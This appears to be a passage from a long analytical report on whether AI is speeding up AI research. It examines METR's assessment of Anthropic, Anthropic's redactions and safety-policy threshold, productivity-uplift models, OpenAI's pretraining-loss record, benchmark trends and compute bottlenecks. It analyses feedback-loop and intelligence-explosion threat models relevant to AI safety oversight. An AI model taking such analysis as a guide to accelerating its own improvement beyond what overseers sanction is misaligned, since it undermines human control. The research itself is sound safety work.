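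Even if AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, people still direct the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. METR's investigation strongly supports the claim that AI already speeds up AI research, but only indirectly supports the claim that AI could soon do the research alone.

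### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe. Bot Mutiny summarizes these items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are also missing.

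The redactions make one of METR's two main conclusions harder to check than the other. Outsiders can examine the claim that progress has sped up, because METR published the AECI graph and others have already fitted their own lines to it. They can also make specific objections to the benchmarks or the choice of dates. But they have to rely almost entirely on METR's word for the claim that AI is the main cause.

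Mowshowitz reads the redactions as a sign that the full case is stronger than the published one. This is plausible because METR saw all the evidence and reached a firmer view than the graph alone would justify. He also says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt at Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Those expectations make it less likely that confirmation bias led them to their conclusion.

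But the missing evidence does not all support the same conclusion. METR says that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Brinsa attributes the estimate of a doubled pace to most of the METR staff on the project, which implies that some were not persuaded. Anthropic's reason for redacting also gives it a reason to withhold evidence for other explanations. It would want to keep a new training technique from competitors, for example, but a skeptic would need to know about that technique to show that AI was not responsible for the faster pace.

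A reader can reasonably treat METR's 80% as the opinion of well-informed people with no financial stake in the answer. That is stronger evidence than a company's own statement but weaker than a result that a second team could reproduce. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the full report.

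### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration

Whether AI caused a fast pace of progress also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. The version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By Cotra's summary, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also be a plausible reason for the speedup, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

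Anthropic's public statements moved toward this threshold within three months.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Public risk report | AI speeds up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the risk report | Central estimate just below 2 |
| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Speedup of at least 1.5 |
| Early November | Share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
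| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold |
| November 10 | Company filing | Anthropic has met the threshold |

In its August risk report, which covered the models of February to July, Anthropic kept the risk from automated research at "low", though with noticeably less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, so they could no longer show how close a model was to doing the research on its own. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the speedup in the report as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. METR's figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic with its own past, so the two figures would match only if AI were the only thing that had changed.

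The private version of the report was less definite than the public one. Brinsa writes that Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". By METR's arithmetic, one leading indicator in the private version pointed to progress 1.97 times as fast. In METR's view, "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

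METR was right about this, because no available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. The AECI estimate alone has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it made a question with nearly even odds sound settled. In its review of the risk report, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

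Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has crossed the policy's threshold. This is a fair reading of the central estimates, but the policy's wording leaves some room for doubt. METR's baseline is the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI mattered. METR says its estimate could be too high, partly because the historical rate may have been unusually slow. But the policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic only expects, which is how the company could declare the threshold met on November 10.

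### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra estimates the productivity gain in three steps.

She begins with the fact that effective compute is the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Researchers can speed up the algorithms, but chips arrive at the same rate as before, so the algorithms have to make up the whole difference. If overall progress becomes *p* times as fast, and training compute used to grow *c* times as fast as algorithmic efficiency, then

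speedup in algorithmic progress = *p* + (*p* − 1) × *c*

For a doubled pace, the formula gives 2 + *c*. Cotra's estimate of about 2.5 to 3 therefore assumes that training compute used to grow at between half and the full rate of algorithmic progress. She widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. If AI is credited with a pace of 1.8 instead of 2, the formula gives 2.2 to 2.6.

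The next step assumes that researchers' labor and experimental compute matter equally for improving algorithms. In the Cobb-Douglas model each then has an exponent of one half, and the uplift must be the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress. Cotra therefore gets an uplift of 4 to 9. The table shows how much this result depends on the exponent.

| Exponent on labor | Uplift if algorithms improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
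|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 1/2 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| 1/3 | 8.0 | 15.6 | 27.0 |

The exponent of one third corresponds to the estimate that salaries make up a third of the cost of developing AI models. Under Greenblatt's formula, which applies an exponent of 0.55 directly to the overall pace, an uplift of only 3.5 is enough to double that pace.

Cotra's step also assumes that experimental compute kept growing at its old rate, but METR's confident statement about compute concerns training, not experiments. If Anthropic shifted a larger share of its chips to experiments, or ran its experiments more efficiently for reasons unrelated to AI, its researchers would have needed less uplift from AI to produce the same result.

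Last, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up easy discoveries sooner, so an uplift that doubles the pace at first will not keep it doubled. She raises her estimate to about tenfold and says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

The size of this adjustment depends heavily on how long the acceleration has lasted. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year, sustaining that pace required research effort to triple every year too, and algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast. After three months, they are about 1.5 times as efficient as they would have been at the old pace. Research effort then has to be another 1.5 times as large to sustain the new pace. With an exponent of one half, that takes 2.3 times as much labor, which raises the required uplift from 6.3 to about 14. After six months, the required uplift would be about 33.

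An uplift of 33 is hard to believe, given that Anthropic's researchers still choose most of the projects and review much of the output. If AI has been the main cause of the doubled pace for half a year, at least one of the model's assumptions must be wrong. Ideas may be running out more slowly than the model implies, or people may depend less on experiments. Alternatively, AI may have been the main cause for only a few months, which is consistent with METR's account of late 2025. The measured pace therefore fits a wide range of uplifts, and ten is a reasonable guess within that range.

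As in Kwa's estimates, uplift here means how much faster researchers do every part of the job. Cotra stresses that giving each researcher a team of ten would not produce a tenfold uplift, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved a tenfold uplift by hiring any number of people.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12 times from the company's internal models, and Cotra finds that this agrees surprisingly well with her own estimate. The agreement is less impressive because a reported uplift of 5 or 25 times would have fitted almost as well. When Anthropic published the earlier fourfold figure, Redwood Research asked what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it. Without that information, the twelvefold figure may reflect enthusiasm as much as output. Still, the figure rose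 from 4 to 12 between March and the autumn, which is the direction one would expect if the models had become much more useful.

A high uplift is not clearly good evidence for an explosion, because the more uplift it took to double the pace of research once, the more it will take to double it again. On Cotra's assumptions, and leaving aside the scarcity of ideas, AI's uplift to researchers' productivity would have to rise about fivefold, from between 6 and 9 to between 30 and 49, for the pace to go from twice its old level to four times. Cotra's argument that the acceleration could compound holds only if AI's usefulness grows at least that fast.

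### One company and well-specified tasks

These findings cover only Anthropic. The company may have been ahead of its competitors in using AI for research, or behind them in adopting large-scale reasoning training. Either would make its acceleration a poor estimate of the industry's. The lower figure for all developers is a reason to be cautious about applying "twice as fast" to AI in general.

The benchmarks are also narrow. They consist of clearly specified tasks, and METR says their link to broader real-world capability is uncertain. This is a strong objection to the claim that AI's effect on the economy is about to double, but a weaker one to the feedback loop, because improving algorithms involves many clearly specified tasks. However, AECI could also rise because developers train models on work that increasingly resembles the tests. dprkay suggests that benchmarks and training may also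 respond to each other in a way that tends to produce straight lines. METR suggests that Anthropic tunes less than other developers, but Anthropic could still be tuning more than it used to, which would raise its scores over time.

Anthropic may have wanted METR to find fast progress. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Evidence of fast progress would appeal to investors. It also suited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models on September 12, while METR was still at work. But the company's August report had given the public a more modest impression than its private figures supported, which is hard to explain if Anthropic was trying to advertise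 its progress. Since METR chose its own methods, the more realistic danger is that the evidence was selective, because Anthropic decided which requests to grant and what the public would see.

### What the finding adds to the feedback-loop calculation

METR's work has led Tom Davidson of Forethought to expect AI to automate AI research sooner, because AI is already better at the work than he had realized and is improving faster (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). He has changed his mind less about whether full automation would then lead to an intelligence explosion.

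His reasoning follows the same loop as the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. He thinks METR's findings are most informative about the link from capability to research labor, since a moderate rise in ECI apparently brought a large rise in productivity. They are less informative about the link from labor to total research effort. A doubled pace without a matching surge in compute refutes the strongest claims that experiments are a bottleneck, but the bottleneck could still appear later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case progress would slow if training compute stopped growing.

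Both inferences depend on AI having caused the acceleration. If reasoning training caused it instead, the doubled pace shows little about what extra labor can achieve. Davidson points out that this explanation still poses a problem for skeptics. If researchers made twice the progress without much more effort, research was more productive than expected, which strengthens the final link of the loop, from research effort back to capability. This effect may be temporary, however, because a single rich discovery raises the return to research, and the return can fall again once researchers have exhausted it.

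## Pretraining loss, public benchmarks and the rate of discovery

METR's finding of a doubled pace concerns one company, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence for it. If AI is speeding up AI research more generally, other measurements should show it too. Three public measures give conflicting results: OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict text, the benchmark scores of released models, and counts of new discoveries.

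### What pretraining loss measures

OpenAI published its record on November 22, 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The measure is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The model's loss is the average over every token in a test text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

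A model that predicts text better can also compress it more, and Pachocki thinks most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training such a compressor on a very large amount of data. He wants AI companies to use loss as a shared basis for safety limits, which is why OpenAI released figures that could help its competitors. Lorica (2026) also argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

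### OpenAI's loss since February 2026

In their analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability a model gives to the right token rises by about 2% a year at the older rate and 17% a year at the newer one.

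METR has since widened its estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) from the Swedish news site Techkoll. Even a fourfold change is much larger than the one METR measured at Anthropic.

Scaling laws, the regularities that relate loss to training compute, would predict the opposite. Their usual form is

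loss = *E* + *k* × *C*^(−α)

where *C* is effective compute, *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and *k* and α are constants. Each doubling of compute removes the same fraction of the remaining loss above *E*. As that remainder shrinks, so does the gain from each doubling. A company whose effective compute grew by a constant percentage every year would therefore see its loss fall more and more slowly.

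The same formula shows how implausible a sevenfold increase is. For loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute has to grow at least 7.1 times as fast. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which makes algorithms 2.8 times as efficient each year. Together, these trends increase effective compute about 12-fold a year. If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing at that rate before February, it would now have to be growing about fifty-million-fold a year.

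More likely, the earlier period was unusually slow. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining now grows 12-fold a year, it grew only about 1.4-fold a year before the break. We can't tell from the ratio of seven which period was abnormal.

### Catching up, compute, data and the test set

Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. He adds that GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, scores about the same as GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. Part of the drop in loss in 2026 therefore only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached.

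*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous author gw, argues from this that METR's graph can be explained without assuming that AI helped with the research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used chips it already had for several larger training runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 are long enough for this, since outsiders think the largest runs take three or four months.

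gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" and faults METR for leaving it out. It deserves that status, because it explains both the flat years and the date of the break. It also makes a prediction. Catching up comes to an end, so if OpenAI's loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027, the explanation will look much weaker.

More training compute could also account for some of the fall. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest training compute estimate in the database that Our World in Data uses, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. OpenAI's chart plots loss only against date. Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

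Better training data is another possible explanation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of methods and datasets typical of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used about a hundred-millionth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra, so the proportions may be different at the frontier. But data matters especially here because OpenAI measures loss on code. Adding more or better code to the training data will lower that loss by more than it improves the model in general.

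OpenAI acknowledges that there is not much test text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. He also passes on a concern that the record does not correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would make the later models look worse than they are. That could have flattened the curve in 2024 but cannot explain a fall in 2026.

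The sevenfold figure describes the curve but doesn't measure how much AI contributed to it. Cotra and Denain discuss how to interpret the change and what further data would help. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, but it has published no similar estimate for OpenAI. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, partly from AI, as early as 2027, but this forecast is not evidence that AI caused the break in February 2026.

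Anthropic's own loss curve, published on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), gives another reason to favor catching up as the explanation. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different test data, so the curves are not directly comparable. Still, METR found the best evidence that AI is accelerating research at Anthropic, so if AI were the main cause of the faster fall in loss, one would expect a break in Anthropic's curve at least as sharp as the one in OpenAI's.

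### Why capability scores did not follow

A sudden improvement in base models should make the finished models better too. According to Techkoll, METR found no matching break in ECI or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) applies MCI, among other measures, to public models.

Models have become more capable before with little change in loss. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration equates each doubling of training compute with 4.5 ECI points, so a 22-point gain is equivalent to about 30 times as much compute. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic also brought big gains in capability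 and hardly any change in loss.

In a note of December 5, three METR researchers suggested that something similar could explain the discrepancy in 2026. Models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning before an answer. ECI and MCI let models write as much as is useful, so a model can gain a lot on both without predicting text any better. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from using additional output better until 2025 and more from pretraining afterwards. Capability scores would then have kept rising at about the same rate while loss suddenly began to fall. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

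Models with downloadable weights provide a rough check on how much loss leaves out. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that ECI scores among models with the same loss rise over time at 52% of the rate at which the best open models improve, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. This means pretraining loss doesn't capture about half of recent progress among these models. The result was the same whether he measured loss on code, web text or other data, which makes OpenAI's choice of code somewhat less worrying. He is unsure whether any of this applies to the leading closed models.

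### Naam's claim and the public trend

In a September essay, Naam judged the feedback loop to be several times too weak to sustain itself and argued that public data showed no runaway acceleration. The public ECI record largely supports the second claim. The one clear acceleration, around the arrival of reasoning models, came too early for AI systems doing research to have caused it. Epoch AI dates it to April 2024 in the ECI, where the best score then grew almost twice as fast as in the previous two years. In METR's time horizons, Epoch dates it to October 2024, when growth sped up by 40%.

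Epoch AI looked for the same acceleration in four measures and found it in three. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, which may be why progress there continued at a steady rate. This is further evidence that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration of 2024, since the acceleration appeared mainly where developers had applied that method.

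Scores have kept rising at the new rate, which has hardly changed. The table's record scores come from Epoch AI for the first two intervals and from Epoch AI's *Models* for the last.

| Interval between record models | Change in best ECI score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to August 2025 (GPT-5) | 144.6 to 150.0 | 15 |
| August 2025 (GPT-5) to March 2026 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 150.0 to 158.6 | 15 |
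| March 2026 to September 2026 (OpenAI's best model) | 159 to 166 | 14 |

A runaway process would make the last column grow from row to row. These data can't exclude a modest acceleration, because each score is uncertain by two or three points. An error of 2.5 points at one end of the last interval would change that interval's rate by about five points a year. The table also ends in early September, before the strongest models of the autumn, though METR still found no break in its December note.

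The industry's steady trend is compatible with faster progress at Anthropic. According to nostalgebraist, the two leading companies each sped up once, at different times, so the frontier has not sped up twice, to four times its original pace. Anthropic's models had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI's from the start, which let Anthropic catch up. When a follower overtakes the leader, the best score in the industry may rise no faster than before, at least at first.

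An index's results also depend on which tests it includes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he couldn't get a clear explanation of why Anthropic's index and Epoch's differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics drives the upper end of Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's most closely, because coding agents matter more for starting a feedback loop. This is reasonable, but outsiders can't reproduce Anthropic's scores, whereas they can inspect Epoch's.

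### Unreleased models and single steps

A trend in released models is based on release dates, which can be months after companies began using the models. A constant delay doesn't change the slope, but a growing delay makes progress look slower. Suppose a company improves by 15 points a year, and its delay grows from two months to five over one year. The models it releases that year will show only nine months of progress, or about 11 points. A shrinking delay would make progress look faster.

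Adding unreleased models, as METR did for Anthropic, avoids this problem and extends the line by several months. However, the added models are not always independent of the others. In METR's graph, dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and took each pair to be different versions of the same pretrained model. The models in each pair were 1.6 to 1.7 points apart, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. Counting both makes the trend look better supported than it is, because each pair reflects a single pretraining run.

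A new model can also raise the level of performance without changing the pace of progress. GPT-4, the clearest case, led the ECI for about a year after March 2023, according to Epoch AI, while no later model has led for much more than three months. An analyst who extrapolated from the scores up to GPT-4's release would have expected rapid progress, but the top score then stayed flat for about a year.

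Anthropic's released models show how much the choice of dates can affect the measured rate of progress. In Epoch's ranking, the company's models scored 158 on May 28, 2026, 163 on June 9 and 164 on September 1. The slope is 23 points a year if measured from the May model to the September one, but only 4 if measured from the June model. Five of the six points gained since May came within twelve days, when Anthropic released a much better model.

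A company can produce a one-time jump above the trend by spending an unusual amount on one model, but this brings future gains forward and leaves less to gain soon afterwards. A lasting increase in the pace of progress needs a lasting cause, such as researchers becoming permanently more productive. Detecting such an increase requires several models in a row, each further above the old trend than the one before.

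### Have discoveries become more frequent?

Benchmarks consist of problems that someone has already solved. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked instead at new knowledge. For *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), they collected public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms, and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. They counted every discovery, whether people or AI made it. AI agents gathered and analyzed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain.

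Security flaws showed the sharpest rise. The last column converts each partial count for 2026 to a full-year rate.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | 2026 rate as a multiple of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 |
| cURL (data-transfer tool) | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 |

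It is unclear how many of these flaws AI found. AI or AI-security firms are credited with finding 27 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL, but only 1.3% of Microsoft's. Trivial flaws do not explain the whole rise, since the share of cURL flaws with the lowest severity rating fell from 7 of 9 to 22 of 36. One database recorded 45% more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers had exploited. Attacks often come months or years after disclosure, so that gap may narrow.

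In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush judged an acceleration likely but hard to measure. Monthly submissions in combinatorics to the main preprint server almost doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743, but not every paper contains a discovery. Famous lists of open problems provide a stricter count. By August, AI had helped to resolve three entries on such lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, which is on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century. For comparison, mathematicians resolved just under two problems a year from Ben Green's list of 100 between 2019 and 2025. Solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős increased sharply in 2026, but they had also increased in 2024, for reasons nobody has explained, and the dates are unreliable.

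The study counted one Millennium Prize problem solved since 2000 and treated the list as too sparse to show anything. As gw mentions, an OpenAI model has since solved another problem on the list, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The case for acceleration in mathematics is therefore stronger than it was in August.

Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in any of seven series on algorithms, the area that matters most for recursive self-improvement. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and the only contribution credited to a language model made the program 0.6% faster. The theoretical limit on fast matrix multiplication has improved six times since 2010, each time by a tiny amount and through a human proof. In the NanoGPT speedrun, five of the contributions came from AI, but they account for a fairly small share of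 the progress. Records there have fallen regularly since September 2025 after months with little movement, possibly because contestants used AI without mentioning it. The company Hiverge used AI to cut the record for training an image classifier by 23%, which is not exceptional compared with earlier gains in that contest.

This result is puzzling because a computer can check a faster program as easily as it can confirm a security flaw. If ease of checking were all that mattered, the discovery of faster algorithms should have sped up as well.

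Spending may explain part of the difference. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing security flaws, and nobody has spent comparable sums on Stockfish. Some of the algorithms may also be near their limits. Or AI companies may be keeping their discoveries secret, since they have little reason to publish a better training method. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one important program 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. Secrecy could hide a lot of progress like this, but it can't explain the lack of change in chess programs or matrix multiplication. The public record is therefore some evidence that AI doesn't yet speed up algorithmic research of every kind, but only weak evidence about the methods AI companies don't publish.

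### Better algorithms and their causes

Those private methods appear to matter a lot. In his December post, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. That threshold is about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. However, Kaplan says that outside estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high, and the same could be true of estimates for OpenAI's models.

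Kaplan's statement removes one objection to the idea of a software-based feedback loop. If capabilities had come mostly from larger training runs, AI that only improved algorithms would have had little effect. But the statement does not show that AI made the improvements. People did nearly all of the work when algorithms became 2.8 times as efficient each year between 2012 and 2023. Showing that AI is responsible would require evidence that algorithmic efficiency is growing faster than human researchers, with their present numbers and resources, could have managed alone.

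Measured efficiency can also rise without any new ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many methods work better at larger scales. In his invented example, a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run makes it four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times as large. A company that only bought more chips would then record a gain that looks like better algorithms. Davidson thinks the distortion is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs do not grow much in that time. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

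Growth in experimental compute is a stronger alternative to AI as an explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that more productive researchers have more ideas to test, so a company has good reason to give them more chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labor and experimental compute doubles the pace of software progress, and labor accounts for 55% of that increase in logarithmic terms. Applying this share to the 80% of Anthropic's acceleration that METR credited to AI reduces AI's share to 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half.

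This depends on Anthropic having increased its experimental compute as fast as its researchers' productivity, and the company has not published figures that would show whether it did. Self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without growing outside inputs, so any speedup from additional chips does not count toward it, whatever Anthropic's reason for buying them. AI can still get credit for the extra compute in an account of what caused the acceleration, since the chips would have been less useful without it.

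## Compute, data and other possible bottlenecks

If Anthropic's researchers needed more chips to turn AI's help into faster progress, a chip shortage could later keep that progress from accelerating. This is the strongest technical case for skepticism. Research needs several inputs, and AI makes only some of them abundant, so the argument holds even if AI becomes as good at research as the people it assists.

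### Compute for experiments

AI companies use only a small part of their research compute to train the models they release. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the other 90% to experiments. Estimates for Chinese companies and for the open OLMo 3 models are similar.

A large share shows that companies value experiments, but not what would happen if AI multiplied the number of researchers while the number of chips stayed the same. That depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between labor and research compute. Kwa used the same measure for code and other research work. The table shows how much total research effort grows if compute is fixed and the two inputs start with equal weight.

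| Increase in research labor | σ = 0.5 (complements) | σ = 1 | σ = 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Million-fold | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

If compute and research labor are complements, multiplying the number of researchers by a million achieves little more than multiplying it by a hundred. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that better software alone could then cause an explosion only if each discovery made later ones much easier. In that case, a fixed human staff could produce an explosion without any AI, which they find fairly implausible.

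One estimate of σ, which measures how easily compute can replace labor, is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. If a company can easily replace labor with compute, it will buy so much more compute that salaries become a smaller share of its spending. When compute became 1% cheaper relative to labor, these companies used about 2.6% more of it per employee, so their spending shifted toward compute. That puts σ at about 2.6, which makes the two inputs substitutes.

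Their other calculation gives the opposite answer because it counts experiments instead of raw compute. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers have to run some tests at close to the size of the largest models, which kept growing. As a result, the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though compute itself became cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, as one would expect if researchers could not do without them. This version puts σ at −0.1. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

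Neither result is solid. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct record of research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which is what the second calculation is about. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which by itself explains much of the close fit. Epoch's figure implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs, rather than a third as much. Because the calculation depends on changes over time, using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant. If the true ratio has shifted a lot, both estimates could be wrong.

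Skeptics and their critics disagree mainly about whether better researchers need fewer or smaller experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a team that can use experiments a thousandth of the size to predict frontier results can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. If AI kept getting better at such predictions, the number of useful experiments could grow without new hardware.

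METR's finding at Anthropic is some evidence against the most pessimistic view. If AI doubled the pace of research through an uplift of about ten times, as Cotra estimates, limited compute has weakened AI's effect without canceling it. If σ were zero, AI could not have sped up research unless the supply of experiments had also grown, which it may have.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies determine whether labor and compute are complements by randomly varying how much of each their research teams receive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone helped little but doubling both helped a lot, they would be complements. Theory cannot replace such data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI takes over research tasks that only people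 could do, but leaves bottlenecks in experimental and training compute to future work.

### Algorithms that need larger training runs

A company with plenty of chips for experiments could still be held back if its largest training runs stopped growing. Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the sources of that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models, removed modern components one at a time, and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same loss.

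Most of the changes individually made training less than twice as efficient. Together they made it 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying their separate gains would predict 21.7 times. Even with published estimates for untested changes included, the explainable gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

Scale explained most of the rest. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, replaced an older design, the LSTM. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the target loss became harder to reach. Extrapolating to a typical 2023 training budget gives a 352-fold advantage. Developers also learned to divide a growing budget better between model size and data, which brought a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

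If training compute stopped growing, methods like these would stop becoming more valuable. New ones would also be harder to find, because a method that pays off only at a larger scale may look unimpressive in every test a company can afford. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capabilities = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capabilities from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further, even to a million, adds nothing until the company gets more compute.

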